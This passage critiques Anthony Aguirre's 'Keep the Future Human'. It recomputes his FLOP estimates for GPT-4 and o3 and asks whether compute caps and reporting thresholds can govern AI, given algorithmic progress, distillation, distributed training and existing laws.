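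This correction is an original calculation, and OpenAI has not confirmed the leaked figures, but Aguirre's estimate for training supports it. The leak put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, and 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to his figure of 2 × 10²⁵. If generating one token took 560 TFLOP, training would have taken three times that for each of the 13 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 40 times the computation used in the largest known training run, and a thousand times what Aguirre reports for GPT-4 two footnotes earlier.

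In the same footnote, he takes a lower estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model from an Nvidia brochure. By the usual rule, that model needs 0.81 TFLOP per token and about 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 50 times too high.

On a more charitable reading, Aguirre's range describes the hardware a company needs to run such a model. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a server with eight of them is rated at about 8 × 10¹⁵, well within his range. But generating text uses only a small part of that speed, because the chips spend most of their time fetching weights and other data from memory. The chips can use the same weights for many people's requests at once, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which a rack of 72 newer chips becomes more productive until it is serving around 870 users.

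Epoch AI uses 10% as a rough estimate of typical utilization. At that rate, the eight-chip server would have about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for generating text, which by the corrected figure is enough to serve about 200 people at 7 tokens a second each. The charitable reading therefore gives a plausible speed for the whole server, but not for one model keeping pace with one person, which Aguirre says he is estimating. The difference matters for the legal limit on speed that he proposes.

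### The estimate for o3 is also too high

In another footnote, Aguirre writes that o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI question. A competent person might need 10 to 100 seconds, so he concludes that matching human performance took something like 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

ARC Prize's table lists 5.7 billion tokens for the more expensive setting. That is the total for all 100 puzzles, since at $80 per million tokens it comes to $456,000, the cost listed for the whole set. Each puzzle therefore took about 57 million tokens in that setting and about 335,000 in the cheaper one.

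OpenAI has not published o3's size. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, deliberately choosing a high figure, and if o3 was the same size it needed about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The results are then:

| Setting | Score | Tokens per puzzle | FLOP per puzzle | FLOP/s to finish in 10–100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attempts | 75.7% | 335,000 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ | about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁵ |
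| 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | 57 million | about 1 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 × 10¹⁷ to 1 × 10¹⁸ |

Even in the expensive setting, Aguirre's figure for each question is about 100 to 1,000 times too high. The calculation behind this comparison leaves out the extra computation needed to process earlier text in long passages, which is unlikely to account for a hundredfold difference. To reach even 10²¹ FLOP per question, o3 would have needed about 9 trillion active parameters, more than 30 times the leaked number for GPT-4. Aguirre may have mistaken the total number of tokens for the number per question, since 5.7 billion tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each come to about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the bottom of his range.

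In the main text, Aguirre writes only that longer reasoning needs "hundreds or thousands" of times more speed to match human performance, which holds up better than his footnote. In the cheaper setting, o3 would have to produce 3,350 to 33,500 tokens a second to finish a puzzle in human time, roughly 500 to 5,000 times the 7 tokens a second he allows for ordinary text. In the more expensive setting, the multiple is about 80,000 to 800,000. These comparisons don't depend on the size of the model.

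## Does the primer show that compute is the lever for governing AI?

The primer only partly shows that compute is the lever for governing AI. It gives good reasons to think that more compute makes AI more capable. But a legal limit on compute depends on two things the primer doesn't show: that governments can control compute, which Aguirre argues five chapters later, and that developers will always need so much of it.

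### From computation to control

Aguirre's full argument has four steps. Developers know only one way to make powerful general AI, which is to train and run neural networks with enormous computations. More computation makes these systems more capable. Computation is easy to count, and the hardware for it is scarce and comes from very few companies. Governments can therefore hold back superintelligence by limiting computation.

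The primer covers the first two steps. The third comes in chapter 8, where Aguirre contrasts software, which anyone can copy and send abroad at almost no cost, with the hardware that AI needs. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the relevant chips. TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the hardware.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the same case in more detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that large AI data centers are hard to hide, that suppliers can refuse to sell someone a chip, that regulators can count chips and operations, and that the supply chain has bottlenecks. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy than chips. By their estimate, fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips, so controls could leave ordinary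 electronics alone.

The third step is therefore fairly strong, but the primer gives weaker support for the first two. It explains that more compute improves a system when the design stays the same. But a cap works only if a developer with less compute can't get the same result by changing the design, and Aguirre's own footnote on data and algorithms suggests that a developer can.

### What the proposed limits would allow

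Aguirre proposes a reporting threshold and a hard cap, each with one figure for total computation and one for speed:

| | Total computation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Nobody may exceed | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

In both rows, a cluster running at the speed cap would reach the cap on total computation in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Chapter 8 applies the 10²⁷ cap to all the computation behind a system's output, including the computation used to run the system. An agent working at the speed cap, with each step building on the last, would have to stop within 116 days even if its training had used no computation. Two of the essay's appendices apply the same figure to training alone, so legislators would have to choose between the two versions.

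They would also have to say what counts as an operation. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s. The H100 figure is right at 16-bit precision, which the primer recommends as the standard. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for an H100, but this assumes that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. Without that shortcut, an H100 is half as fast, so it takes about 1,010 of them to reach the threshold.

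Aguirre's figure of 100 B200s is too low at 16-bit precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, the chip performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 440 chips. The figure is about right only for 4-bit arithmetic, at which each chip performs 9,000 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 200 B200s would therefore be over the threshold if a regulator counted 4-bit operations the same as 16-bit ones, but well under it at 16-bit speed. Aguirre does ask for conversion factors between precisions. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warns that rules without such details leave loopholes that are easy to exploit.

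A bigger problem with the speed cap comes from Aguirre's thousandfold error about the computation a model needs to keep pace with a person. With the error corrected, a system at the cap could run about 25 million copies of GPT-4 at human speed, rather than the about 33,000 his figure implies.

The cap also equals his inflated estimate of the speed o3 needed to match people on visual puzzles, which may be why he chose it. If he meant to hold reasoning systems to roughly human speed, the cap is far too high.

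"Keep the Future Human" could lower its proposed speed cap a thousandfold, from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But about 100 H100s can reach the lower cap, while reaching the current one takes about 100,000. Far more organizations could own or rent 100 chips, so it would be harder to keep the promise that the rules would affect only a few major companies.

### Better algorithms need less compute

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, which is only his reporting threshold. He acknowledges that if the most capable AI became more efficient at this rate, a compute limit would not be useful "for very long".

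Estimates for language models are mostly higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that found a 2.83-fold annual saving, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the saving could be tenfold or more, but stresses how uncertain the estimates are. It also suggests that much of the saving may come from better data.

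The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pretraining.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP to shrink to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, from image recognition | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83 times | 4.4 years |
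| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 6.6 to 2.6 years |
| Amodei | about 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI's high figure | 10 times | 2 years |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 20 to 13 months |

MIRI's figure probably overstates how fast a cap would lose its effect. It measures *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly developers become able to match an existing leading model with less compute. These developers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its model's answers, which they couldn't do if a cap kept anyone from building the leading model.

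Even the lower estimates may not hold under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress came from the growth of compute, which a cap would stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that developers needed a lot of compute to find and test the best improvements.

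This supports Aguirre's claim that caps buy only a little time. The largest known training run used about half the compute his cap allows, so developers can already test ideas at close to the permitted scale. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of the compute allowed under the cap to train, and they are much more capable than the models Aguirre was writing about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that AI systems could speed up the search for better algorithms.

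Aguirre's main answer is to let an international agency lower the cap "to compensate for better algorithms", a power he proposes in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*. This would work in principle, but each reduction would restrict more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so a cap at that level would forbid a large part of the industry's output.

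A lower cap would also be harder to enforce. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million and noted that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. If that continues, the same run will cost about $1.3 million by 2029. Regulators would then have to watch for runs that a small company could afford.

Sastry and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Aguirre's. They suggest that controls on compute may delay a capability rather than prevent it, so society should use the delay to prepare. On this view a cap can still be worth having, but its value depends on what governments do with a few years, and the primer doesn't help readers judge that.

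### Longer reasoning and distillation

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it if it uses enough computation to answer. But a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Another method is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

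Aguirre's accounting rules, in Appendix A, deal with both. A distilled model's total includes the computation used to train its "teacher". Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁵ to generate examples with it, and trains a small model on them with 10²⁴. The small model's own training is well below every threshold, but under Aguirre's rules its total is 5.11 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total also includes fine-tuning. The speed cap limits how much computation a system can apply to a problem at once.

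Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger share of training, so Aguirre's broader count now looks like the better choice.

Aguirre's total is hard to measure because chips can record how many operations they perform, but not whether a passage in the training data came from another model. Appendix A traces AI-written material back through every model that produced it, stopping only where a person has made a significant change. Text from the web now includes a lot of AI writing, so on a strict reading a new model's total would include the compute used to train many older ones. Aguirre is right that compute is easy to count in a data center, but his rule also requires counting it across all the earlier models that contributed to a new one, which is much harder.

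The rules also don't count the compute used on discarded models when a developer trains several and people choose which to keep. A company could make a hundred attempts at 10²⁵ FLOP each, using 10²⁷ in all, and report only the 10²⁵ behind the model it kept. Developers find better algorithms largely through such experiments, so much of the work that would make the cap obsolete is exempt from it.

The speed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, so a fixed limit in FLOP/s would have allowed proportionally more work.

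### Training spread over distant sites

Aguirre's plan also relies on the connections between chips. In a footnote, he writes that "at least currently" developers need very fast connections to train large models. His sample plan applies stricter checks to clusters that have such connections and can reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Fast links matter because chips training the same model have to combine their results after each step. For a model with 280 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, this means exchanging about 560 gigabytes. The links inside an H100 server run at 900 gigabytes a second, so they take about 0.6 seconds to transfer that much data. An ordinary internet connection of one gigabit a second takes about 75 minutes.

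But sites don't have to combine their results after every step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites merge their copies. In the example above, this would cut the delay to about nine seconds per step. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. In 2025 it used a scattered network to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because separate machines can generate answers without waiting for one another.

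Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap, so it doesn't refute his footnote about large models. But it shows that the need for fast links depends on the training method. Large companies are also connecting their data centers, and Nvidia sells equipment for running AI work across several sites, though such sites are too big to hide.

If these methods work at full scale, a developer could avoid the stricter checks by using 100 separate clusters of 900 H100s, each just under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% of their rated speed, the clusters would together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months. Aguirre's legal cap would still apply, because it covers the total computation wherever the chips are. The developer would also need 90,000 chips, and a registry that tracked chips from the factory could reveal the purchase. Distributed training is therefore a reason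 to track chips as well as clusters. Aguirre would also build security features into the chips to help enforce the limits.

### A first filter or a hard limit?

Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He adds that unless a compute cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious harm. His caps are mainly meant to stop superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing to deal with AGI. The primer's statement that computation will be "crucial" to preventing uncontrollable AGI might lead a reader to expect a much stronger claim.

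Heim and Koessler draw a different conclusion from the same weakness. They support thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but think tests of the models should usually decide which safety measures developers must take. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on an evaluation when the threshold is a filter, but nobody can build the model when it is a ban. Evidence good enough for a filter may therefore be too weak for a ban.

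Hooker doubts that fixed thresholds work even as filters, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. But the two models differ less in compute than in size, because Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 has about a twentieth as many weights, but by the usual formula it took about a fifth as much computation, so the example still supports her point, though less strongly.

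Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use thresholds the way Heim and Koessler recommend. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, agrees with Hooker that training thresholds don't capture inference. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. That could suit Aguirre's reporting rule but not his cap, because a limit that rises with the industry's models can't hold the industry back.

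Current laws use compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the Act also allows regulators to use other indicators, which could catch a distilled model below the threshold.

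California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents. A 2023 executive order required reports above the same figure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not put a training threshold into law. These measures are clear precedents for Aguirre's reporting rule but not for his cap. California's threshold may already be too high to cover many leading models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.
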